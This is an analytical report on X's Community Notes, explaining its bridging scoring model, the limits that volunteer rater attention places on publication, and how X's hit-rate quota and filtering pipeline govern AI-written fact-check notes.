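# Volunteer rater attention as a limit on AI-written fact-check notes

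## How a proposed note is rated and published

Community Notes is the fact-checking system of X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, usually with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate those notes, and a note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X leaves that decision to the raters and states on its help page that its own teams cannot edit a note.

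Twitter began the programme in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot with a small group of users in the United States. In November 2022 the company renamed it and started showing well-rated notes on the main site, and over the next two years it let in members from the rest of the world. Competitors have since built their own versions. Meta runs one on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its *Community Notes* page describes it as fully launched in the United States and in testing in sixteen Latin American countries. TikTok runs a similar programme called Footnotes.

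Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems propose notes, and by mid-2026 they wrote about half of the notes X published. Only people may rate notes, and human-written and AI-written notes draw on the same pool of volunteer ratings. The size of that pool could therefore limit how many corrections reach readers. That depends first on how X uses ratings to decide whether to publish a note.

### From submission to a status

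Suppose a user posts a photograph of a flooded street and claims it was taken yesterday. A volunteer finds the same photograph in a 2019 newspaper article and proposes a note that links to the article. At this stage, only Community Notes members can see the note.

Most established X users can join Community Notes. They need an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). New members may only rate notes. Each member has a rating score, which rises when their rating of a note matches the note's final status and falls when it does not. They may write notes once the score reaches 5, so all human writers have first been raters. AI writers never rate notes and are admitted after their operators put them through automated checks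 on a batch of practice notes.

A member who opens the flood note can rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can add reasons, such as insufficient sourcing or a missed key point. People mostly rate notes on posts that appeared in their own feed, so they may already hold a view on the subject. X also shows some members notes picked at random, and marks those ratings as "population sampled" in its public data. Researchers use these ratings as a check on the ratings of people who chose their own notes.

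Every note has one of three statuses:

- **Needs More Ratings.** Each note starts here, and most stay. This is a *waiting note*, and only members can see it.
- **Currently Rated Helpful.** Raters with different viewpoints agree that the note helps. This is a *published note*, and everyone on X sees it under the post.
- **Currently Rated Not Helpful.** Raters agree that the note does not help. This is a *rejected note*, and members have to click to see it.

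X's software recalculates the scores about once an hour. When the flood note passes, X holds it for another 30 to 60 minutes before showing it to the public. The note's status can change until two weeks after the volunteer submitted it. X then locks the status permanently, so a note still waiting at that point never appears.

Ratings determine both whether a note is published and whether it stays published. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X had displayed between November 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their published status because the agreement among raters did not hold as more ratings came in.

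The label "Needs More Ratings" poorly describes many of the notes that carry it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the policy institute R Street's study of seven months of public data, separates the waiting notes into two groups. Some have reached too few people. Others have dozens of ratings, perhaps most of them favourable, but X's software blocks them because the favourable ratings come largely from one side of the political spectrum. X gives this second group the same label because raters from the other side could still rate the notes favourably.

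### The scoring model

A simple vote count would let the larger or the more energetic camp publish whatever it liked. X uses a *bridging algorithm* instead, a scoring method that gives weight to agreement among people who usually disagree. It works by predicting each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

In symbols, for rater *u* and note *n*:

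$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The software counts Helpful as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The mean $\mu$ is a baseline common to all ratings. Leniency $i_u$ is high for a person who marks almost everything Helpful and low for one who rarely does. The viewpoints $f_u$ and $f_n$ are positions on a single line that runs from negative to positive. The software infers a rater's position from which notes that person has liked and disliked in the past, compared with everyone else, without being told their politics. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

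The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness, and the decision to publish depends on it. If ten people from the same end of the line mark the flood note Helpful, the model can account for that by moving the note towards their end, and $i_n$ barely rises. If five come from each end instead, any position that raises the prediction for one group lowers it for the other. Viewpoint then cannot explain why both groups approve, so the model has to raise $i_n$.

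The software estimates all these numbers at once, for roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. It also adds a penalty that grows as each value moves away from zero, which limits the influence of a handful of ratings. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03). The model therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, and raises a note's helpfulness score only for approval that shared viewpoint doesn't explain.

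To be published, a note must have an $i_n$ of at least 0.40. Laprevotte (2026) lists two other main conditions in *Needs More Ratings*. The note's viewpoint score must be within 0.5 of zero, and its Helpful ratings must outnumber its Not Helpful ratings by a minimum margin.

### Why the number of ratings matters

The penalty on helpfulness has a side effect that bears directly on the supply of volunteers. Laprevotte works it out as follows. Take each rating the note has received and subtract what the model would have expected from the mean, the rater's leniency and the two viewpoints. The remainder is that rating's support for the note. Hold the other values fixed, and the best-fitting helpfulness score for a note with *k* ratings is

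$$i_n = \text{average support} \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

The penalty acts as if every note began life with about nine extra ratings of zero support. Real ratings have to outweigh them. With few ratings the fraction is small and drags the score down; with many it approaches 1 and hardly matters. The average support a note needs to reach 0.40 falls accordingly:

| Ratings received | Fraction of average support that counts | Average support needed |
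|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

If the model expects a rating of 0.2 from each of the flood note's raters, a Helpful rating adds 0.8 of support and a Not Helpful rating subtracts 0.2. Five Helpful ratings out of five give a score of 0.29, and the note stays unpublished. Ten out of ten give 0.42, which is enough to pass. Nine out of ten give only 0.37, which is too low, but eighteen out of twenty, the same rate of approval, give 0.48, which passes comfortably. A note therefore needs both a high rate of approval and enough ratings, so a good note on a post that few members see can fail because too few of them rate it.

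Even a favorable rating can lower a note's score. The score works like an average, and a Somewhat Helpful rating from one of these raters counts as 0.3, so it lowers the score of a note that has just reached 0.40.

The nine phantom ratings prevent a few early enthusiasts, or a few accounts acting together, from publishing a note before anyone else has looked at it. This protection requires a steady supply of volunteers' time.

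The counts observed on the platform fit the arithmetic well. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who belong to the team that runs the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note generally needs at least 10 ratings before X publishes it and at least 5 before X rejects it. These are practical minimums, and most published notes have far more ratings, with a median of 57 in Laprevotte's data.

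Miller and colleagues found that 54% of notes waiting between 2 and 29 June 2026 had fewer than 10 ratings, which gave them effectively no chance of publication, whatever their quality. The team points out that members can propose notes on posts few people see, and can skip notes they don't care for. A low count may therefore mean that members chose not to rate a note, or that few of them saw it. The other 46% had reached the minimum number of ratings but not enough agreement. R Street's explanation that most notes wait because the system receives far more than its volunteers can evaluate fits the notes below the minimum much better than those that reached it.

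The model described above, known as Core, is the main one X uses, but X has added others over the years. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, a paper whose data now extend to June 2026, found that Core, an "expansion" model and the main variants of each decided 89.4% of the notes in their sample. When they recalculated the scores with X's published code, no published note fell below 0.40. A newer model, the Gaussian scorer, entered service on 10 November 2025. It scores notes after Core and can publish some of them on fewer ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt only Core and found that 59.2% of the notes X had published since that date met its two main conditions. Part of the shortfall arises because the rebuilt version reproduces Core only moderately well, but some of it must reflect decisions by other models. The 0.40 threshold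 and the nine phantom ratings therefore describe the central mechanism but don't predict the outcome for every note.

### The size of the volunteer pool

The nominal pool of raters is very large. R Street counted 1,407,713 people enrolled in March 2026. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues give almost the same total, 1,408,000, for people who had written or rated at least one note by June. The close match is odd, because people can enroll without taking part. But most enrolled people do seem to have rated at least one note, since Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, counted approximately 1.3 million who had done so by 2 December 2025.

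Only about 605,000 people rate notes in a given month, and around 40,000 write them, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. Although that is about fifteen raters for every writer, each published note needs ratings from at least ten people, drawn from both ends of the viewpoint spectrum, within two weeks and preferably within hours.

By 2 December 2025 members had given about 184 million ratings to 2.2 million notes, or some 84 per note. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that 658,489 notes in 2025 flagged a post as misleading, with an average of 83.5 ratings each, and 151,298 defended a post as accurate, with an average of 78.5. That comes to about 67 million ratings, or between 5 and 6 million a month. If 605,000 raters are active in a typical month, they give an average of about nine ratings each that month, though about a fifth of raters give four fifths of the ratings.

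The number of ratings per note is just as uneven. On posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify, notes flagging the post as misleading had a mean of 186 ratings and a median of 56. A few notes on famous posts collect far more ratings than most, so the average of 84 is a poor guide to what an ordinary note receives.

Members also write notes that defend a post by arguing that it needs no correction. X does not show these notes to the public, so they take up ratings without adding to the corrections that readers see. In 2025 they made up nearly a fifth of all notes and drew nearly a fifth of the ratings. Raters were already giving a good share of their attention to this internal debate before any AI writer arrived, though arguments about wasted attention tend to focus on machines.

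Roughly one in ten proposed notes is published. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of the notes written since January 2024 had been published and 87.1% were waiting, which leaves about 3.5% rejected. The *publication rate*, published notes divided by all notes submitted, has changed little over the years. It was 10.0% in the data that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* used for late 2022 to mid-2024, and Laprevotte's figures for November 2025 to August 2026 give 10.7%. Meta reports a lower rate, 6%, for its own system.

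Delays in gathering ratings can also make a note miss most of its potential readers, even if it is eventually published. According to Laprevotte, published notes on X appear an average of 26 hours after the post. By then, most misleading posts are well past their peak audience.

### The arrival of AI writers

On 1 July 2025, X announced that outside developers could build what it called AI Note Writers. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quotes the accompanying promise that the notes would appear only "if found helpful by people from different perspectives – just like all notes." Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025) described the purpose as speed and wider reach. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. It labels AI-written notes in purple on the rating form but scores them the same way as all other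 notes. X limits how many notes each AI writer may submit in a day, based on how its earlier notes fared.

R Street counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. In March, AI writers produced 12.7% of all new notes. People kept writing at about the same pace, between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, so the AI-written notes increased the total number for raters to review.

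AI writers' share of published notes rose faster than their share of submissions. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the online publication Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X. Indicator said power over the system was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes.

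X's own AI writer is called Community Writer, and Miller and colleagues, whose team built it, have published its code. It operates through several accounts and, they report, under the same entry checks and limits as outside developers' systems. Over four weeks in June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of published ones. It submitted notes on roughly 38,000 posts, several times the combined output of all AI writers in February. Of the posts with a published note in June, 59% had at least one published note written by Community Writer or another AI system, and 42% had no note proposed by a person.

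Miller and colleagues found that the number of notes published per day, averaged over four weeks, rose 86.0% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. They credit AI writers with much of the rise. However, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes on fewer ratings, was introduced between those dates, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from that of the AI writers.

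These counts also leave out a second route by which AI drafts reach volunteers, a pilot called Collaborative Notes in which an experienced writer flags a post and a language model drafts the note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes the next steps. Automated checks reject drafts that look like spam or score low on estimated accuracy, and the model may try again up to ten times. Members then rate the remaining draft with the usual three answers and can suggest changes in their own words, which the model may use to write a new version. X is slow to replace a version that raters have found helpful and quicker to replace one they have rejected. Volunteers therefore help revise notes as well as rate them, and a single post can take up their attention several times.

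## The case for limiting how many notes machines submit

Before X admitted any AI writers to Community Notes, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) described how they could overwhelm the system, and listed "rater overload" as one of the risks. The paper also proposed the division of labour between people and machines that X went on to adopt. Three of its authors worked on Community Notes at X.

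The worry is that language models make notes much easier to write without making them equally easy to rate. A person who wants to correct the flooded-street photograph has to find the 2019 article, read it and word the note, and that work limits how many notes one person proposes. A language model does the same job for almost no money or effort, so its operator has little reason to hold back a doubtful draft. Each extra submission takes up the volunteers' time rather than the operator's, and AI writers can't share the work because they are not allowed to rate notes.

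Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that a well-designed machine would write notes only where they matter, on posts that are spreading widely, look misleading or have drawn requests from users. They thought there might still be too many notes, because a model can draft one for every such post. Spreading raters over a larger pool could "dilute the impact of the most genuinely critical notes", including good notes written by people as well as those written by machines.

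Andy Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, objected on similar grounds when X announced its plans. He warned of adding to "the already significant burden on human reviewers", in remarks reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

People had produced a backlog of unrated notes without official AI writers. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) examined 1.76 million notes submitted up to March 2025 and found that 8% of the English notes from 2024 had never been rated, compared with 17% of those from early 2025. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because DDIA downloaded the data in mid-March, when raters had had only days to see the newest notes.

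Li and colleagues suggested screening notes before raters see them and reusing approved notes on similar posts. They did not recommend a cap on submissions. A cap is cruder, but it doesn't require anyone to judge which drafts are good, and X built one into the system that AI writers use.

### How extra notes can reduce the number published

More notes could mean fewer corrections because of the scoring formula, which gives a note with *k* ratings a score of average support × *k*/(*k* + 8.97). A note with an average support of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

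Now suppose volunteers have 180 ratings to give and spread them equally:

| Notes sharing 180 ratings | Ratings each | Score | Notes published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 0.48 | 5 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.30 | 0 |

With ten notes, X publishes all ten. If an AI writer adds ten more of the same quality, each of the twenty gets 9 ratings and X publishes none of them. The extra notes take half the ratings, so readers lose ten corrections.

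Notes with less support from raters need more ratings. A note with an average support of 0.7 needs 12 ratings, and one with 0.5 needs 36. Spreading raters' attention across more notes would therefore do the most harm to notes that win agreement only narrowly, which may well include notes on divisive subjects.

The drop from ten published notes to none is abrupt because the example makes two strong assumptions. One is that raters divide their attention equally among notes. In practice they don't, and AI-written notes are more likely to get little attention. In the data from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, AI-written notes had a mean of 33.1 raters and a median of 12, while human-written notes had a mean of 75.6 and a median of 23. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test that compared 1,614 AI-written notes with 1,332 human-written ones, found medians of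 22 raters for the AI-written notes and 51 for the human-written ones.

Extra notes can do less damage when raters divide their attention unevenly. If five of the twenty notes get 30 ratings each and the other fifteen get 2 each, X publishes five. If raters ignore the ten new notes, the first ten still pass. Notes on widely seen posts also get more ratings than they need. A published note typically has 57, but at an average support of 0.6 it needs only 18 to qualify. Competing notes would still delay it. If they halve the flow of ratings from three an hour, the note takes twelve hours to qualify instead of six, and people keep seeing the misleading post in the meantime.

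The other assumption is that the pool of ratings is fixed. But members mostly rate what appears in their own feeds, so a machine's note on a post with no other notes may attract a rating that no other note would have received. Volunteers also can't all rate every note. DDIA found that 37% of Spanish notes from 2024 went unrated, compared with 8% of English ones, and that the Spanish share then fell to 15% in early 2025 while the English share rose. These opposite changes suggest that there are several separate pools of attention, each with its own shortage. An AI writer that submits many notes on English-language politics may therefore do little harm to a Spanish note about a local scam.

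Braga (2025), in *DDIA Public Comment to the Meta Oversight Board on Community-Driven Content Moderation*, attributed the unrated notes to contributors' limited "ability (or incentive)" to rate them. A cap on submissions helps if volunteers lack time, but much less if they have time and don't want to rate the notes available.

The formula also complicates the case for limits, because the number of phantom ratings, now about nine, is not constant. Laprevotte derives it by multiplying the penalty of 0.15 by the average number of ratings per note in the whole dataset, currently about 60. If the number of notes doubled and the number of ratings stayed the same, the average would fall to 30 and the phantom ratings to about 4.5. A note with 9 ratings and an average support of 0.6 would then score 0.40 and pass. On the formula alone, spreading the same ratings perfectly evenly over more notes would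 therefore not lower a note's score.

That correction would be slow, because the average covers about 3 million notes accumulated over years. Adding 300,000 notes with no new ratings would reduce the phantom ratings only to about 8.2, and the note with 9 ratings would still score just 0.31. Fewer phantom ratings would also mean less protection against small groups that try to push a note through early. The worked example is therefore a fair guide to how a sudden surge would affect notes competing for the same raters, but not to the long run. Whether notes have in fact received fewer ratings each since AI writers arrived is a separate empirical question.

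### The quota X built

X ties each AI writer's daily allowance to its *hit rate*, which is published notes minus rejected notes, divided by all the notes counted. A rejected note therefore cancels out a published one, and a waiting note adds to the total but not to the score. Giving every AI writer the same allowance would treat very different writers alike. Columbia Journalism Review found that where raters reached a consensus, they judged notes helpful much more often for some AI writers than for others.

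Miller and colleagues give the full algorithm. For an established writer, these are the daily limits at several hit rates:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The daily allowance rises faster at higher hit rates. Each extra percentage point adds seven notes a day between 5% and 10%, and sixty between 15% and 20%. A writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% may submit ten times as many notes, so an operator gains far more by improving its notes than by sending weak ones in bulk.

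The standard is demanding compared with how human-written notes perform. Raters approve 10.4% and reject 9.0% of human-written notes that have at least 10 ratings or a verdict, and the difference gives a hit rate of 1.4%. The formula would allow an AI writer with that record four notes a day, which X raises to its usual minimum of five.

X applies several other limits alongside the main scale. If at least 8 of a writer's last 10 notes to receive a verdict were rejected, X limits it to 2 notes a day. If at least 3 of the last 5 were rejected, the limit is 5 a day. These checks ignore notes still awaiting a verdict, so they respond quickly when a machine's notes get worse, but they can also restrict a good writer after a few unlucky verdicts. If verdicts were independent, a writer whose verdicts are favourable 70% of the time would still meet the second condition about 16% of the time. A writer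 that has submitted fewer than 20 notes in total may submit 10 a day.

X also limits how quickly established writers can increase their output. They may submit no more than five times their average daily output over the previous 30 days, though the minimum of five still applies. A writer that has averaged 20 notes a day and reaches a 20% hit rate may therefore submit 100 the next day instead of 500. This slows a surge but doesn't prevent it, because a writer that used its full allowance every day would raise its average and reach 500 in about twelve days.

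X also restricts which posts AI writers may work on. It supplies candidate posts in four feeds, graded by how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. A new writer sees only the smallest feed, which held an average of 428 posts a day in June 2026. To move up, it must have written at least 100 notes, with a hit rate of at least 5% and no more than 10% rejected. For access to the largest feed, which has about 24,400 posts a day, a writer's published notes must also outnumber its rejected ones by at least 100 over 90 days.

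When a writer's long-run rate is below 5%, X also calculates the rate for its last 20 notes and multiplies the higher of the two by 300 to set the daily limit. Oddly, this can give a writer with a lower long-run rate a higher limit. A writer with a long-run rate of 4% and a recent rate of 20% could submit 60 notes a day, while one with a steady 5% could submit 15. The rule is presumably meant to let a writer that has fixed its faults recover quickly.

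### Notes that do not count

The most important detail is which notes count toward the hit rate. X calculates the rate over the last 14 days and over the last 100 notes, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out any note that has fewer than 10 ratings and no verdict. Miller and colleagues explain that X did not want to penalize writers for covering posts that few people see. That aim is reasonable, since a note on such a post may still be accurate.

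But leaving out notes with fewer than 10 ratings removes the penalty for failure when ratings are scarce. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes in a fortnight. Raters approve 12 and reject 2, while 36 are waiting with at least 10 ratings and 50 are waiting with fewer. If every note counts, the hit rate (approvals minus rejections, divided by notes counted) is 10%, which allows the writer 50 notes a day. Leaving out the 50 thinly rated notes raises it to 20%, which allows 500 a day. Raters may have spent up to 450 ratings on those 50 notes, and none of them would count in the writer's hit rate.

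A weak note on a popular post will probably collect ten ratings and lower the operator's hit rate, while the same note on a post with a small audience will probably not count against the operator. An operator with spare quota therefore has a reason to submit notes that are unlikely to succeed on obscure posts. This wastes a limited amount of rater attention, because few members see such a post and some of them would not have rated anything else, but it is still the kind of waste the quota exists to prevent.

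DDIA identified an apparently automated account, writing mostly about cryptocurrency scams, that had submitted more than 43,000 notes by March 2025, before the AI programme began. X had published 3.1% of them. If the quota had applied and counted every note, the account could have submitted at most 9 a day, against an average of about 29 if it was active throughout the four years of data. But if two thirds of its notes had fewer than 10 ratings and were left out of the count, and raters had rejected none, its hit rate on the remaining third would have been about 9%. The quota would then have allowed some 45 notes a day, more than the account was writing.

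AI writers may not be able to avoid the rule by deleting bad notes. Miller and colleagues state that deleted notes still count towards the total in a writer's hit rate. They do not specify whether this includes a note deleted after only four ratings, which the 14-day calculation would otherwise ignore.

The same exclusion weakens the quota's best defence against overload. In principle, if raters became too stretched to approve good notes, writers' hit rates would fall and so would their allowances. A drop from 20% to 15% would cut a writer's allowance from 500 notes a day to 200. But the first effect of overload is that more notes stay below 10 ratings, and the 14-day hit rate leaves those notes out. If half of a writer's notes fell short of 10 ratings for this reason and the other half were approved at the same rate as before, its allowance would not change.

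### Many accounts, no overall ceiling

X applies the quota to each account and sets no limit on the total. Miller and colleagues counted 19 active AI accounts in June 2026. At 500 notes each, those accounts could submit 9,500 a day, while people and machines together were proposing roughly 3,500. Each additional successful account raises the possible total by 500 a day, even if no more volunteers join.

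One operator may also run several accounts. X's own Community Writer does this to test new features while keeping a reliable version running, according to Miller and colleagues. In the four weeks from 2 June, it submitted first notes on about 38,700 posts and later revisions on nearly 1,400. That is about 1,430 submissions a day, almost three times the limit for a single account.

To submit at that volume, the Community Writer would need 29 accounts at a hit rate of 10%, 8 at 15%, or 3 at 20%. If it used six accounts in June, the number DiResta counted in October, and divided the work equally, each would have needed a hit rate of about 15.6%. But X published its notes on about 9.1% of those submissions. If every note had counted toward the hit rate, six accounts with that average record could have submitted roughly 260 notes a day between them, and subtracting rejections would lower that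 figure. The estimate is rough, because accounts can differ and the published figures count posts rather than notes, but it suggests that most of the Community Writer's volume depended on the rule that ignores notes with few ratings.

X may also have a second limit. Its developer documentation lists a maximum of 250 requests a day for the function that submits notes, which is hard to reconcile with a quota of 500. If the lower limit applied to each account, 1,430 submissions a day would have required at least six accounts. DiResta counted six, though the match could be a coincidence.

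Because the allowance rises so steeply with an account's hit rate, an operator can also gain by sorting posts between accounts. Suppose two accounts each handle a mix of easy and hard posts and each have a hit rate of 15%. Together they may submit 400 notes a day. If the operator gives the easy posts to one account, raising its hit rate to 20%, and the hard posts to the other, lowering its hit rate to 10%, the two may submit 550 notes a day, even though the notes are no better. A per-operator quota would remove that advantage, provided X could tell who was behind each account. X currently requires a verified email address and phone number.

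### The reply that writers earn their quota

Defenders of the system can answer that the total is high because volunteers have approved so many of the notes. No AI writer starts with an allowance of 500 notes a day. A writer has to earn that from the same raters the limit protects, and loses it if they turn against its notes. This applies to the Community Writer too, although X both sets the rules and runs the accounts that benefit most from them.

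A hard limit would also deprive readers of some corrections. The Community Writer had notes published on about 130 posts a day in June. If X had limited it to 500 submissions a day, and this had reduced good and bad notes in equal proportion, about 85 of those posts a day would have lost their notes. People would have written notes for some of them, but they had proposed none on many of the posts where X published a note that month.

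This is a good argument against a low flat cap. It is a weaker defence of the present quota, which rewards success per note even though ratings are the scarce resource. Suppose two writers each submit ten notes and have two published, and each published note receives 40 ratings. The first writer's other eight notes stall at 12 ratings each, while the second writer's other eight start long disputes and stall at 150 each. Both writers have a hit rate of 20% and may submit 500 notes a day, but the first has used 176 ratings and the second 1,280. An allowance based on ratings used per published note would let the first writer submit more notes than the second.

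Some of an AI writer's notes can also be much less likely to be published than its average note. The Community Writer sometimes tries again on a post it had passed over, or submits a revised note while its first is still waiting. In June it did this about 2,480 times, and X published 5.5% of these notes, compared with 9.3% of the writer's first attempts. A tighter quota would push an operator to drop submissions like these first, so X could probably reduce the load on raters by a larger percentage than it reduced the number of published notes.

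## The case for filtering notes before raters see them

A quota limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, while filters determine which of its drafts reach raters. Miller and colleagues describe contributors' attention as a finite resource, and they designed the Community Writer to discard drafts that are unlikely to be published. If its filters work well, the number of notes it drafts matters much less than the number it submits. Drafts cost so little to produce that an operator can discard most of them.

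In the four weeks from 2 June 2026, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 published. Sending every draft to raters would have roughly tripled the total number of notes proposed by people and machines, though the quota would have prevented this.

Discarding a bad draft early also prevents some harm that raters can't undo by voting the draft down. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note stating that an MSNBC clip of a protest in Boston dated from 2017, though the clip was new. Raters never approved the note. But according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz later deleted a post he had based on it.

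### From user requests to a submitted note

The Community Writer takes its posts from X's four feeds, which rank posts by user demand. Users can formally request a note, and X also counts indirect signs of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether a post is true. One such question can put a post in the largest feed. The post moves to smaller feeds as it receives more formal requests, and X considers whether each requester's earlier requests led to published notes. Waiting for more requests improves the selection, but the posts are older by then. The median post was 185 minutes old in the largest feed and 604 minutes old in the smallest.

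The Community Writer then estimates which posts are worth attempting. For this, X trained a small neural network, the Notable Post Model, on past posts from the feeds. The training data recorded whether X had eventually published a note on each post, whoever wrote it. The model's inputs include:

- the post's views, likes and replies, adjusted for its age
- its language, its text and whether it contains pictures or video
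- the author's follower count and the record of earlier notes on that author's posts

The model predicts whether a note on a post will be published, not whether the post is false. Publication depends on the audience as well as the facts. X applies the model to every feed except the smallest.

Two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, research the remaining posts. CN Grok is a version that X trained further on Community Notes data. Both can search the web and X and examine images and video. Either model may decline to write a note if the post needs no correction or the model finds no adequate source. Otherwise, each writes up to three drafts. The Community Writer keeps the best draft from each model, using ClaimOpinion, a small classifier that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

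The chosen drafts then go through a set of automated checks called rejectors. One of these, the Helpfulness Rejector, is another customised version of Grok that predicts whether raters will approve a given note on a given post. X runs it five times per draft and lowers the threshold for passing when more users have asked for a note.

The Recent Context Rejector checks for repeated mistakes. It compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 most recent published notes and with its 100 most recent notes that raters rejected or the software deleted. Since X publishes about 130 of the writer's notes a day, the published examples go back less than a day.

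The Screenshot Rejector handles posts with pictures or video. For the flood note, it would receive an image of the post and an image of the whole 2019 article. If the note claims that the photograph is old, the article must contain that photograph. A report of some other flood in 2019 would not be enough. If the draft fails, X runs the check three more times, and the draft must pass all three. The check is meant to catch mistakes like the one about the Boston protest.

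If drafts from both models pass, the Community Writer submits the one from CN Grok. On a random 10% of posts it may submit both.

The Community Writer may also revise its note if it is still unpublished after one hour, and again after three. A Revision Rejector compares the new draft with the original and passes it only if it differs meaningfully, for example by citing a better source or making a stronger argument. In June the Community Writer drafted revisions for 35,993 posts, submitted them for 1,363 and had them published on 78.

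### The largest feed in June 2026

Miller and colleagues report how many posts from the largest feed remained after each stage:

| Stage | Posts | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Appeared in the feed | 682,889 | 100% |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 | 17.1% |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 | 11.2% |
| Had a note submitted to raters | 8,981 | 1.3% |
| Had a note published | 946 | 0.14% |

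The Notable Post Model removed five out of six posts. The language models wrote no note for about a third of the remaining posts, and the rejectors filtered out 88% of the drafts. Raters received a note on only about 1.3% of the original posts.

Even after this selection, only 10.5% of the submitted notes were published, which is close to the rate for Community Notes as a whole. The filters have kept machine-written notes at about the usual standard while letting the Community Writer work through far more posts, most of which need no correction. X could set stricter thresholds and submit fewer, better notes, so it partly controls how many reach raters.

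In *Briefing* (2026), DiResta and two journalists at Indicator put the publication rate for all of X's AI accounts at about 9%, counting deleted notes. That rate is similar to those of the best other AI writers and lower than those of some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues find a small advantage over other AI writers when they exclude notes with too few ratings, but the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.037).

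The smaller feeds show how X adjusts the filters to demand. In this table, "coverage" is the share of all posts with a published human-written note that appeared in the feed, measured before and after the Notable Post Model removed some posts.

| Feed | Posts kept by the model | Drafts submitted | Submitted notes published | Coverage before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 100% | 28.4% | 10.5% | 24.3% → 24.3% |
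| Second smallest | 86.4% | 29.8% | 7.9% | 52.5% → 51.4% |
| Second largest | 54.4% | 20.2% | 9.6% | 70.3% → 64.9% |
| Largest | 17.1% | 11.7% | 10.5% | 73.4% → 55.8% |

The rejectors may be too lenient on the second-smallest feed. In that feed, 988 posts got a published note, about as many as in the largest feed, but the submitted note failed on 11,508 others, compared with 8,035 in the largest feed. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Community Writer may already have handled the easier cases by the time a post reaches a smaller feed. Still, users' requests for a note appear to be an imperfect guide to whether raters will approve one.

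### The price in missed corrections

On the largest feed, the Notable Post Model removed 83% of all posts and 24% of those on which a person's note had succeeded, which cut coverage from 73.4% to 55.8%. The model is clearly good at choosing posts, since a post it kept was about 15 times as likely to have a published human-written note as one it dropped.

Much of that loss may only be delay. A post dropped from the largest feed can return in a smaller one, where the filter is looser, if more users request a note. After filtering, the second-largest feed still covered 64.9% of posts with a published human-written note, more than the largest feed did. If almost all of those posts had first appeared in the largest feed, the model permanently excluded at most about 8.5 percentage points of the original 73.4. However, the median post in the second-largest feed was 529 minutes old, nearly six hours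 older than in the largest, and a note written that much later will miss many of the post's readers.

The coverage figures also count only posts that a person had successfully corrected, so readers of those posts got a correction anyway. Filtering out a post does more harm when nobody else writes a note on it, and that harm is harder to measure. Miller and colleagues give no coverage figures for the later stages, where the language models and rejectors eliminated 92% of the posts the first filter had kept.

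### Posts that the filters tend to skip

Divisive posts are an obvious risk for a filter trained to predict publication. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a false rumour spread that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X published none of the fifty notes meant to correct it, because raters could not agree. In the Notable Post Model's training data, such a post counts as one where no note succeeded, just like a harmless joke. With enough similar examples, the model can learn to avoid election rumours or authors whose posts often start disputes.

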